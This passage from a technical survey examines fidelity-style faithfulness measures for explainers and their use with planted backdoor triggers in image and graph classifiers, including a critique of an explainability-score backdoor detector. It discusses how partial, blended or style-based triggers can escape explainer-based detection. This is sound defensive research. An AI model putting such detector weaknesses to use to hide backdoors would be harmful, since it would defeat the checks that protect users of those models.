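The names are even less consistent in the graph literature. *GStarX* (2022), which presents an explainer based on game theory, and *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022) use plain "fidelity" for the drop in the model's output when the important features are removed. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses it for a comparison of the model's output on the whole graph with its output on the explanation alone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+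 as starting from an empty input and adding the highest-scoring features, and Fidelity− as deleting features one by one, which is nearly the reverse of Yuan and colleagues' definitions.

| Source | Removal drop | Retention drop |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
| Zheng and colleagues | Fid+ | Fid− |
| *GStarX* | Fidelity | Inv-Fidelity |
| *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* | – | Fidelity |
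| DeYoung and colleagues | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| Jiang and Li | Fidelity | Infidelity |

### Necessary features and sufficient features

The two drops test different claims about a mask, as the two-feature models from the discussion of INFD show. The input has both features. One model's output stays at 1 if either feature remains, while the other's stays at 1 only if both remain.

| Model needs | Features in the mask | Removal drop | Retention drop |
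|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature | First | 0 | 0 |
| Both features | First | 1 | 1 |
| Either feature | Both | 1 | 0 |
| Both features | Both | 1 | 0 |

In the model that needs either feature, the first feature is sufficient but not necessary. The output survives when only that feature is kept, so the retention drop is 0, and it also survives when that feature is removed, because the second can replace it, so the removal drop is 0 too. In the model that needs both, the first feature is necessary but not sufficient. The output disappears in both tests, so the two drops are equal. Judged by the removal drop alone, the first feature would seem irrelevant in the either-feature model and decisive in the both-feature model, while the retention drop alone would suggest the opposite. Subtracting one drop from the other gives 0 for both models.

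A mask with both features gets ideal results on both models, even though they compute different things. Adding a third feature that neither model uses would leave all the results unchanged, so the drops can't show that every feature in a mask matters.

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* expresses the distinction as two percentages. The *probability of necessity* is the percentage of graphs whose predicted class changes when the explanation is removed, and the *probability of sufficiency* is the percentage whose predicted class stays the same when only the explanation is kept. If $y_i$ is the predicted class, the probability of necessity equals the accuracy form of the removal drop, and the probability of sufficiency equals 1 minus the accuracy form of the retention drop.

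Neither drop can show that the absence of a feature caused the prediction, as with the missing red square in the sheep picture. If a classifier predicts "harmless" for every molecule without an NO₂ group, both drops are 0 for every mask of such a molecule.

### The size of the mask

If the mask contains the whole input, then $x^{R} = x$, so the retention drop is exactly zero. The removal drop compares the input with an empty one, so it is usually as large as it can be. Zheng and colleagues call these scores trivially optimal, even though the mask doesn't identify which features matter. If the mask is empty, the removal drop is zero and the retention drop is usually large.

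Between these extremes, mask size still affects both measures. Graph researchers measure it by *sparsity*, the share of features left out of the mask. *FlowX* (2022), which presents an explainer for graph networks, notes that sparser masks tend to have lower removal drops and higher retention drops. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers at the same sparsity. DeYoung and colleagues average their scores over masks containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so the result doesn't depend on a single size.

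Yuan and colleagues compared explainers against randomly chosen edges at a sparsity of 0.7. The table below covers three of their datasets. Graph-SST2 contains sentences labelled by sentiment, BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain, and BA-2Motifs contains artificial graphs with one of two small patterns attached. PGExplainer trains a network to select edges, and SubgraphX searches directly for a good subgraph. Each cell gives the removal drop followed by the retention drop.

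| Explainer | Graph-SST2 | BBBP | BA-2Motifs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.53 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.02 |
| SubgraphX | 0.32 / −0.03 | 0.45 / −0.02 | 0.86 / 0.07 |

SubgraphX did best overall, though not in every comparison. GNNExplainer barely differed from random edges on BA-2Motifs, and its removal drop on BBBP was slightly worse than random. PGExplainer's masks on BA-2Motifs resemble the first row of the two-feature table. The model kept its prediction when given only the edges in the mask, and mostly kept it when those edges were removed. PGExplainer therefore had the best retention drop of any method on that dataset, but its removal drop was far worse than random.

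Most explainers score better than randomly chosen edges, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the measures are correct. This result does show that the measures can detect some real differences. But it can't show that they rank the explainers correctly, because nobody knows independently how good the explainers are on real data.

The row for random edges shows how much of the result comes from the size of the mask. Removing a mask is the same as keeping everything outside it, so the removal drop of a mask equals the retention drop of its complement. At a sparsity of 0.7, the removal test deletes 30% of the edges and the retention test deletes 70%, which causes a larger drop even if the edges are random. On all six of the survey's datasets, random masks had a higher retention drop than removal drop. If the random masks contained 70% of the edges instead, the average removal and retention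 drops would swap. On Graph-SST2 the removal drop would then exceed the retention drop by about 0.18, although the masks would contain no information about the model.

Using one sparsity for all inputs doesn't solve this problem for a detector, which has to compare inputs. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* warns that the same sparsity can have different effects on different graphs, so comparing their fidelity is unfair. For example, a trigger of four fully connected nodes has six edges, and at a sparsity of 0.7 the mask contains 30% of a graph's edges. In a graph with 20 edges, the mask has six edges, exactly enough for the trigger. In a graph with 100 edges, it has 30, so at least 24 are outside the trigger, and removing the mask no longer isolates the trigger's effect. In a graph with 10 edges, it has three, so it can include at most half of the trigger.

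*GStarX* corrects for size by multiplying the removal drop by the sparsity and the retention drop by the share of features in the mask. A mask of the whole graph therefore has a corrected removal drop of zero. However, the correction also makes a large retention drop look small when the mask is small. For a retention drop of 0.8, the corrected value is 0.08 if the mask contains 10% of the graph and 0.40 if it contains 50%.

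### Inputs that the model never saw in training

A more basic objection is that a model trained on complete molecules or sentences is reliable, at best, on similar inputs, and the altered inputs may be very different. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for many of them is an NO₂ group, which has only two bonds. To measure the retention drop, the evaluator gives the model those two bonds without the rest of the molecule. A fall in probability could mean that the group was not sufficient, or that the model can't handle such a small fragment.

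The removal drop has the same problem, though often in a milder form, since the input keeps most of its features. On BA-2Motifs, deleting a random 30% of the edges lowered the predicted probability by 0.49 on average. Part of this drop could be a reaction to unfamiliar graphs, but the average can't separate that from the effect of damaging the attached pattern. The pattern has only five or six edges, so a random deletion of that size damages it more than 80% of the time, and a model that reads the pattern correctly should then become less certain.

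Zheng and colleagues also construct a case in which a perfect explanation scores badly. Their model predicts class 1 if a graph contains a particular long cycle and has at least a certain number of edges. Nearly every graph in the data has enough edges, so in practice the cycle alone determines the class. But when the evaluator keeps only the cycle, the graph has too few edges and the model predicts class 0. The retention drop is then 1, the worst possible result for this model.

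The retention drop is defensible here because the model does check the number of edges, and the cycle is insufficient without them. Whether the drop counts against the explanation depends on whether the explanation is supposed to describe the model's behaviour on all inputs or only on inputs that occur. This matters for a backdoor detector because a trigger alone is also an unusual input. The attacker trained the model to recognise the trigger inside whole graphs, so it may not respond to the trigger alone.

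ROAR, a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues (2019), retrains the model on inputs with the features removed, so that such inputs resemble its training data. Retraining requires more access than the user of a finished model usually has. It also shows only whether a new model can perform well without the features, not whether the original model relied on them. This makes it a poor fit for detecting backdoors, where the defender suspects one particular set of weights.

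Another reply is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in randomly hidden words. They say that the model therefore learns a representation of "no information at this position", so inputs with words removed are familiar to it. This is plausible, because random hiding can produce any combination of missing words, but it is the developers' own claim about their design. The approach also doesn't help a defender who receives a model that wasn't trained this way.

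### Removing a little at a time

Zheng and colleagues propose to keep the model as it is and make smaller changes to the input. Let $E_\alpha(S)$ be a random selection from a set of edges $S$, in which each edge is included with probability $\alpha$. For a graph $G$ and a mask $R$, their *robust fidelity* measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(G) - f_c(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R))\big]$$

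$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(G) - f_c(R \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus R))\big]$$

The first removes a random part of the mask and leaves everything else. The second keeps the whole mask and a random part of the rest. They equal the ordinary removal and retention drops when $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$. If $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, neither changes the graph, so both are zero and uninformative. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so each test deletes about a tenth of the edges it can remove. They average the results over 50 random selections.

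These partial versions measure something slightly different from the full ones. Suppose a mask contains exactly the six edges of a trigger, and the backdoor works only if all six are present. The ordinary removal drop is 1, while the partial removal drop is the probability of losing at least one edge, $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 0.47. If the backdoor works as long as any one of the six edges is left, the ordinary removal drop is still 1, but the partial removal drop is the probability of losing all six edges, $0.1^6$, or one in a million. Partial removal therefore gives much higher scores to masks whose features must all be present than to masks whose features can replace one another.

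Zheng and colleagues tested the measures on four datasets in which the correct explanation is supposedly known. One, BA-2motifs, has 1,000 random graphs, half with a house-shaped pattern attached and half with a ring of five nodes. Another, MUTAG, has 4,337 molecules, with the NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the correct explanations. They spoiled the correct mask by deleting a share of its edges (between 0 and 90%) and adding a share of the wrong ones. The edit distance from the correct mask measured how bad each spoiled mask was. They then held the share of added edges fixed and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the edit distance. Ideally, the correlation would be −1 for the removal drop, which should fall as masks get worse, and +1 for the retention drop, which should rise.

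| Dataset and model | Removal, full | Removal, partial | Retention, full | Retention, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs, GCN | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs, GIN | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| MUTAG, GCN | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| MUTAG, GIN | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The partial versions are perfect in all four rows. The ordinary drops are good in three rows but fail on MUTAG with the GCN, where the retention drop has the wrong sign. An analysis of BA-2motifs supports the proposed cause. Zheng and colleagues compressed the graphs to two dimensions with an autoencoder, a network that learns short codes for its inputs. The isolated patterns and the graphs without their patterns lay apart from the complete graphs, while the partly altered graphs lay among them.

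There are two reasons to discount the perfect scores. First, a detector needs the measure to be reliable on a single input. The correlations are little evidence of that, because they rank averages over many graphs and random masks, and each uses only six levels of damage. Second, they compare masks with the patterns that people believe determine the label, which tests faithfulness only if the models rely on those patterns. Zheng and colleagues consider this a safe assumption because the models are accurate, but on MUTAG, the dataset with the largest improvement in the table, test accuracy was only 0.81 for the GCN and 0.82 for the GIN.

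Every version failed for the GIN on Tree-Grid, where the model classifies the nodes of a tree with small grids attached. Both removal drops had a correlation of +1 with the edit distance, so worse masks got better scores. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task, but its test accuracy was 97%, higher than the GCN's.

For one graph from each of the two datasets, Zheng and colleagues compared the correct mask with a misleading one that is ten edits away and contains no information about the label.

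| Graph and mask | Removal, full | Retention, full | Removal, partial | Retention, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs, correct | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| BA-2motifs, misleading | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG, correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| MUTAG, misleading | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

On the BA-2motifs graph, removing the whole pattern left the prediction unchanged, but removing about a tenth of it lowered the probability by 0.169. If the model uses the pattern, removing all of it should lower the probability more, so the prediction on the graph without the pattern is hard to interpret as evidence about the pattern's importance. On the MUTAG molecule, keeping only the correct group lowered the probability by 0.627, while keeping only the misleading edges raised it slightly. A detector that relied on the ordinary drops would rank the misleading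 edges above the correct group.

The correct mask does better under the partial versions in both cases, but only slightly for the molecule (0.092 against 0.056 for removal). In the molecule, even keeping the whole group and 90% of the other bonds produced a drop of 0.303. Either the model also depends on other parts of the molecule, or even this mild change produces inputs that it can't handle.

The method also depends on keeping the changes small. On Tree-Cycles, another artificial dataset, the correlation for the partial removal drop had the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2. The repeated sampling slows evaluation too. For the GCN, evaluating the correct masks took about 5 times as long on MUTAG and 16 times as long on BA-2motifs. A mask of the whole graph still has a partial retention drop of zero, a problem that Zheng and colleagues say their measures don't solve.

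### Three measures, three different winners

The measures can disagree even when all inputs are familiar to the model. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four binary features and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two features with the highest attribution scores as the mask for each. For INFD, the perturbation removes one randomly chosen feature.

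| Attribution | Mask | INFD (low is better) | Retention drop (low is better) | Removal drop (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best on one measure. The first predicts every single removal exactly, so its INFD is zero, but it has the lowest removal drop and the highest retention drop because features 3 and 4 can largely replace each other. Removing one of them causes a drop of 2 or 1, while removing both causes a drop of 19. The first attribution gives them low scores, which match the single removals but greatly understate the effect of removing both.

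Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score in the cases the example uses, so the disagreement doesn't require a strange model. However, the disagreement depends on the choice of perturbation. If INFD used only the joint removal of features 3 and 4, the first attribution would predict a fall of 3 and the third a fall of 7. The actual fall is 19, so the third attribution would have the lower squared error, and INFD would agree with the removal drop.

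Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a measure of faithfulness has to specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in favour of the explanation, and how to combine the results into one number. The removal drop compares the original input with the original without the mask, and a larger fall is better. The retention drop compares the original with the mask alone, and a smaller fall is better. Each uses only one altered input, so there is nothing to combine. INFD uses many perturbed inputs and averages the squared errors, and a smaller average is better.

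On this account, the measures disagree because they test different claims, so better measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement. The mask alone doesn't show whether its features are meant to be necessary or sufficient, so someone has to decide that from its purpose. Shanklin and colleagues use the example of a bank that must tell rejected applicants the main reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy borrowing add 4 to an applicant's risk score together but nothing separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the credit history and the borrowing 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the borrowing would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the borrowing was recorded wrongly, the notice would give the applicant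 no reason to check it.

Removing one factor at a time would find that problem, but it would miss a penalty of 4 that applies if either factor is bad, because correcting only one leaves the whole penalty in place. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't recommend one measure for every notice. They ask whoever chooses a measure to state and justify their choices.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, examined graph networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction, and found limitations in both the explanations and the measures of faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues (2025), as Shanklin and colleagues report, wrote the faithfulness measures for graph networks as one formula with adjustable parameters, recommended choosing the parameters to suit the task, and questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for these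 networks.

A graph network passes messages along every edge, so every edge may have some small influence on the output. The full mask, which keeps the whole graph, is therefore the only mask certain to have a retention drop of zero, and optimizing an explainer for perfect faithfulness will push it towards explanations that leave nothing out. Backdoors should be an easier case, since the attacker designs one small subgraph to determine the prediction, and an experimenter who plants the trigger knows which edges it contains.

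## Planted triggers as a test of attributions

Nobody knows which pixels a model relied on in an ordinary photograph, so an evaluator has no correct attribution to compare with an explainer's output. A planted trigger provides one. If a model labels a photograph correctly but switches to the attacker's target label when the trigger is added, the trigger caused the switch, and whoever planted it knows where it is. A good explainer should highlight the trigger. Yeh and colleagues also knew where the correct attribution lay in their user study, because they had trained their models to rely on a particular half of the picture.

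Fidelity-based detection assumes that explainers pass this test, since neither drop measures the trigger's effect if the mask misses it.

### Thirty-six backdoored image classifiers

Lin, Lee and Celik (2021), in *What Do You See?*, used planted triggers to test seven explainers. They started from three networks trained on ImageNet (VGG16, ResNet50 and AlexNet) and trained them further on a mixture of clean and triggered images, giving the triggered ones the target label. The formula for a triggered image is

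$$x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern and $M$ is 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere.

Half of the 36 models have one trigger and one target label. The trigger is a greyscale square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half have eight triggers that differ in texture, colour or shape, each with its own target label. The single triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images. The sets of eight were less reliable, and one of them worked only 36% of the time.

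For each model, Lin and colleagues drew 100 test images and kept those that the model classified correctly without the trigger but wrongly with it. This excludes images that already belong to the target class.

Four of the explainers use gradients: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous two. The other three alter the image and measure the effect on the output. Occlusion slides a window across the image. Feature ablation divides the image into fixed groups of pixels and changes one group at a time. LIME covers many parts of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities, much like the regression that minimises INFD.

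### Overlap and recovery

To score a heat-map, Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector on it and drew the smallest rectangle containing all the edges. They compared this box with the trigger's true box by *intersection over union*, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't overlap.

A low overlap can mean that the box is too large or too small. For a trigger of 20 by 20 pixels, a 40 by 40 box that contains the whole trigger has an overlap of 400/1,600, or 0.25. A 10 by 10 box inside the trigger has an overlap of 100/400, which is also 0.25, but it misses three quarters of the trigger.

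Lin and colleagues therefore added the *recovery rate*. They replaced the pixels in the detected box with those of the original image and counted how often the model returned to the true label. This replacement is unusually good for a removal test because, if the box covers the trigger, it restores the original photograph, and the model doesn't have to handle an unfamiliar input. A defender can't run this test because they never see the original.

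The recovery rate also has a weakness, because enlarging the box can only restore more of the original. A box around the whole image has a perfect recovery rate, just as a mask of the whole input has a retention drop of zero. The share of pixels that still differ from the original after the replacement has the same weakness, and only the overlap penalises a box for being too large.

Averaging Lin and colleagues' results over the 18 models of each kind gives the following figures.

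| Explainer | Overlap, one trigger | Recovery, one trigger | Overlap, eight triggers | Recovery, eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
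| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. LIME has the best recovery rate in both halves of the table. But on the models with eight triggers, its overlap is the second worst, and its average overlap on a single model never exceeded 0.70. They report that LIME's box often matched the trigger exactly on individual images, so the low averages must come from images where the box was far off. A high recovery rate with a low overlap suggests that the boxes were too large, because a box that was too small would usually have left enough of the trigger to keep the wrong label.

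Grad-CAM on ResNet50 is a clear case of this. With a 20-pixel square trigger in the corner, its overlap was 0.16 but its recovery rate was 1.00. Lin and colleagues explain that its region covered the trigger completely. A box that covered the whole 400-pixel trigger with an overlap of 0.16 would have an area of about 2,500 pixels.

The bounding box causes some of these errors. If a heat-map highlights a trigger in one corner and a single spot in the opposite corner, the box has to span the whole image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, the overlap for a trigger of 20 by 20 pixels would be 0.008, while the recovery rate would be perfect. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their boxes can handle only one trigger at a time.

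The averages also include results from some very small samples. For VGG16 with triggers of different shapes at random positions, every recovery rate is a multiple of one quarter, and for ResNet50 every one is a multiple of one seventh, as one would expect if only about four and seven of the 100 images had qualified. The comparison between the two halves of the table is also uncertain, because Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller leftover differences on the eight-trigger models to smaller triggers, of 20 by 20 pixels, but elsewhere give the size of those triggers as 60 by 60.

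Guided backpropagation's results are suspicious for another reason. It had the second-highest overlap on the single-trigger models, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. A square pasted onto a photograph has sharp edges, so an explainer that mostly traces edges may highlight it whether or not the model uses it. Running guided backpropagation on a network without the backdoor would test this. If the square is just as bright in that heat-map, the overlap is not evidence of faithfulness.

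### Parts of a trigger can be enough

Larger triggers were harder to remove. LIME's average recovery rate on the single-trigger models was 0.94 for squares of 20 pixels, 0.84 for 40 and 0.67 for 60. On VGG16, with the square in the corner, the plain gradient's recovery rate fell from 0.73 to 0.45 to 0.24 across the same sizes. Lin and colleagues found that the region the gradient highlighted followed the edges of the larger squares, so restoring that region left much of the square in place.

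Even a nearly perfect box sometimes failed to correct the label. In one AlexNet example, Lin and colleagues replaced almost all of a small trigger with the original pixels, but the remaining trigger pixels were enough to make the model give the wrong label. They conclude that it is still hard to clean inputs by finding the trigger with an explainer and removing it, as Februus does with Grad-CAM. Their recovery rates are, if anything, optimistic for such a defence, which doesn't have the original pixels and must generate replacements.

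The same leftover pixels would mislead a detector based on the removal drop. If a mask covers most of the trigger but the remaining pixels still activate the backdoor, removing the masked pixels barely changes the target label's probability, and the input looks clean. The recovery rate doesn't show exactly how often this would happen, because it counts label changes, not drops in probability.

If part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, the correct attribution is unclear, because the experimenter knows where the trigger is but not which of its pixels the model uses. Suppose a model learned to respond only to the left half of a square. An explainer that highlights just that half describes the model correctly but gets an overlap of 0.5, while one that highlights the whole square gets 1. If either half is enough, occlusion with a window the size of half the square gives both halves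 a score of zero, as it did for the two features that could replace each other.

*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* argues that trigger-based evaluation has a basic flaw, because models with ordinary backdoors also respond to patterns other than the planted one. The paper calls this trigger generalisation and limits it by changing how the evaluator trains the backdoored model. Each round of training first searches for a pattern that differs as much as possible from the planted trigger but still produces the target label. It then adjusts the weights to make that pattern ineffective, while preserving the model's performance on clean images and its response to the planted trigger.

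If this training works, only patterns close to the planted one still trigger the backdoor, and an explainer that highlights something else is more clearly wrong. But training can't suppress an alternative trigger that the inner search never finds. The method also makes the test less like a real attack. An attacker has no reason to stop a damaged or partial trigger from working, so an explainer that does well on these specially trained models may still do badly on an ordinary backdoor.

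### BackX and the settings of the test

Lin and colleagues ran each explainer with its default settings and note that other settings might have given better results. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) introduces BackX, a benchmark that also uses planted triggers to compare attribution methods. The paper sets out criteria that a benchmark should meet before anyone relies on its rankings. It also identifies two choices in the setup that can make a comparison unreliable: how the evaluator processes the raw scores, and which of the model's outputs the attribution explains.

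The way an evaluator processes the scores can change which feature ranks first. Suppose a photograph of a dog contains a trigger for "cat", and an explainer gives the trigger a score of +6, the dog −8 and the background +1. The dog's score is negative because it counts against "cat". The trigger ranks first if the evaluator keeps the signs, but if the evaluator takes absolute values, as many heat-maps do, the dog ranks first and the explainer seems to have missed the trigger.

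Both rankings are valid. The signed scores show what raised the output for "cat", and the absolute values show what influenced it in either direction. Yeh and colleagues' randomisation test showed that the choice also matters on real networks. Colour images require another choice, because each pixel has three scores, for red, green and blue. If these are +5, −5 and 0, their sum is 0, but the sum of their absolute values is 10, so the same pixel can appear irrelevant or highly important.

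The choice of output can matter even more. Imagine a classifier with two classes and a trigger that works by suppressing the evidence for the true class:

| | Logit for "dog" | Logit for "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 6 | 3 | 0.05 |
| With the trigger | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |

Removing the trigger lowers the probability of "cat" by about 0.90, so occlusion gives the trigger a high score if the evaluator explains that probability. Explaining the difference between the two logits would also reveal the trigger, since adding it changes the difference from −3 to 3. But if the evaluator explains only the logit for "cat", which is 3 in both rows, occlusion gives the trigger a score of zero. The evaluator would then blame the explainer for missing the trigger, when the cause was the choice of output to explain.

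A benchmark result applies to an explainer with the specific settings used in the test. A defender who chooses an explainer because it found planted triggers should use the same processing and explain the same output as in that test. Both should stay the same when the defender sets a threshold on clean inputs and when they score incoming ones, because scores computed with different settings aren't comparable.

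### Triggers without a fixed place

Randomizing the trigger's position lowered the average overlap for occlusion and raised it for guided backpropagation. Occlusion averaged 0.46 over the nine single-trigger models with a square in the corner and 0.29 over the nine with a randomly placed square. On the eight-trigger models it fell from 0.64 to 0.38. Guided backpropagation rose from 0.43 to 0.56 on the single-trigger models and from 0.44 to 0.52 on the eight-trigger models. A ranking based only on corner triggers would therefore have overrated occlusion.

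Lin and colleagues trace the problem to the fixed steps of occlusion's window and the fixed groups in feature ablation. Suppose the groups are squares of 20 by 20 pixels. A trigger of that size in the corner can fill exactly one group, and a box around that group matches it perfectly. If the trigger is 10 pixels further up and 10 to the left, it covers parts of four groups, and a box around all four has an overlap of only 0.25 with the trigger. A finer grid would help, but it requires more runs of the model. Feature ablation already took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG16, which is slow for a detector that has to check each input as it arrives.

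A randomly placed grey square is still a small, solid object, so good results on such squares are little evidence of how well an explainer finds other kinds of trigger, some of which aren't confined to a small area. An attacker can blend a faint pattern into the whole image. The correct box is then the whole image, which an explainer could match without using any information about the model. In text, the trigger can be a sentence structure or a writing style, so no single word is the trigger, and deleting a few words might leave the structure intact. On graphs, an attacker can attach the trigger to any nodes, and explainers recover it unevenly.

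### From the trigger to ordinary evidence

Finding a planted trigger is an easy test for an explainer, because attribution is harder on ordinary images. A trigger is compact and looks the same every time, and the model has been trained so that the trigger overrides everything else. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, the evidence is spread over ears, fur and legs, and part of it may be enough for the model to classify the image.

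For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if its input contains the trigger or at least one of two ordinary features, and 0 otherwise. The backdoored input has the trigger but neither feature, and the clean input has both features but no trigger.

| Input | Occlusion's scores | Removal drop of the full cause | Retention drop of the full cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Trigger 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | First feature 0, second feature 0 | 1 | 0 |

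Occlusion works perfectly on the backdoored input, where removing the trigger changes the output from 1 to 0. On the clean input, it gives no credit to the features responsible for the output, as in the earlier either-feature model. The model and the explainer are the same in both rows, so success on the trigger can't establish that the explainer is faithful on other inputs.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If an explainer misses the one feature that the experimenter knows is decisive, there is reason not to trust it on harder inputs, provided the settings were appropriate and the trigger had no redundant parts. Lin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, warning against relying on explainers to debug models, particularly when an attacker may be involved.

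A detector has to give backdoored inputs higher scores than clean ones, and a test on triggered images alone doesn't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. In the example, a mask that contains the full cause gives the same two drops for the clean and backdoored inputs. Occlusion would avoid the false alarm only by accident. Its scores for the two ordinary features are tied at zero, and if the mask contained just one of them, the removal drop would be zero and the clean input wouldn't be flagged. A more faithful explainer would put both features in the mask, and the detector couldn't then tell the clean input from the backdoored one.

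## The explainability score: fidelity minus infidelity as a backdoor detector

Jiang and Li designed the explainability score (ES) for a defender who doesn't know the trigger's shape, size or position, and can't check a graph's label by eye as one could with a photograph of a cat. For each incoming graph, the procedure has six steps:

1. An explainer scores every edge for its importance to the predicted class.
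2. The spread of those scores determines how many edges go into the mask.
3. The model runs on the graph without the edges in the mask, which gives the removal drop ("fidelity"), and on those edges alone, which gives the retention drop ("infidelity").
4. ES is the removal drop minus the retention drop.
5. The defender flags the graph if its ES reaches the highest ES in the clean validation set.
6. The defender deletes the mask's edges from a flagged graph, and the model classifies the rest.

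### How many edges go into the mask

The explainer gives each edge a score, so a graph with 37 edges gets 37 scores. Jiang and Li use integrated gradients from the Captum library. They don't name a baseline, but a natural choice is the same graph with no edges. With that baseline, the explainer raises the weights of all the edges together from 0 to 1, and the scores add up to the predicted class's probability with all the edges minus its probability with none.

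The defender must then choose how many edges to keep in the mask. Deleting too small a mask leaves part of the trigger in the graph, where it may still work, while deleting too large a mask also removes ordinary structure that the model needs. The right size depends on the size of the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

Jiang and Li estimate it from the *coefficient of variation* of the edge scores, their standard deviation divided by their mean:

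$$c_v = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

They reason that a small trigger concentrates importance in a few edges, so the scores vary a lot, while a large trigger spreads it over many edges, so the scores vary less. A high $c_v$ therefore calls for high sparsity, meaning a small mask. They keep $c_v$ between 0 and 1 and use it as the sparsity, so a graph with a $c_v$ of 0.8 gets a mask with 20% of its edges.

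In a hypothetical graph with 100 edges, every trigger edge has a score of 1, and all other edges share the same lower score.

| Score of the other edges | $c_v$, trigger of 80 edges | Edges in mask | $c_v$, trigger of 10 edges | Edges in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 62 | 0.86 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 78 | 0.27 | 73 |

The smaller trigger has the higher $c_v$ in every row, as Jiang and Li expect, but $c_v$ also depends on how much the trigger stands out. With a trigger of 10 edges, the mask has 14 edges in the middle row, which is reasonable, but 73 in the bottom row. In the top row, where the explainer separates the trigger perfectly, $c_v$ is 3, and reducing it to 1 would leave the mask empty. Jiang and Li don't explain how they keep $c_v$ in range, so their masks may behave better than these. Scores from integrated gradients can also be negative,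 and if the positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the mean is close to zero and $c_v$ becomes very large. The result then depends on how the defender rescales the scores before computing $c_v$.

Jiang and Li say that an adaptive mask generalises much better than a fixed threshold, but they report no experiment comparing the two. The adaptive mask can also raise the score of a clean graph. Suppose the graph's evidence is spread evenly over its edges. Then $c_v$ is 0 and the mask contains the whole graph. If the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.95 with all the edges and 0.50 with none, removing the mask lowers the probability by 0.45 and keeping only the mask lowers it by 0. ES is therefore 0.45, although no small part of the graph is decisive. Jiang and Li expect clean graphs to have low scores because their evidence is spread out, but here the even spread enlarges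 the mask and raises ES.

### The original prediction cancels out

Jiang and Li define both drops as averages over a set of graphs, but their detector applies them to one graph at a time. For a graph $G$ with predicted class $c$ and mask $R$, the score is

$$\mathrm{ES} = \big[f_c(G) - f_c(G^{\setminus R})\big] - \big[f_c(G) - f_c(G^{R})\big] = f_c(G^{R}) - f_c(G^{\setminus R})$$

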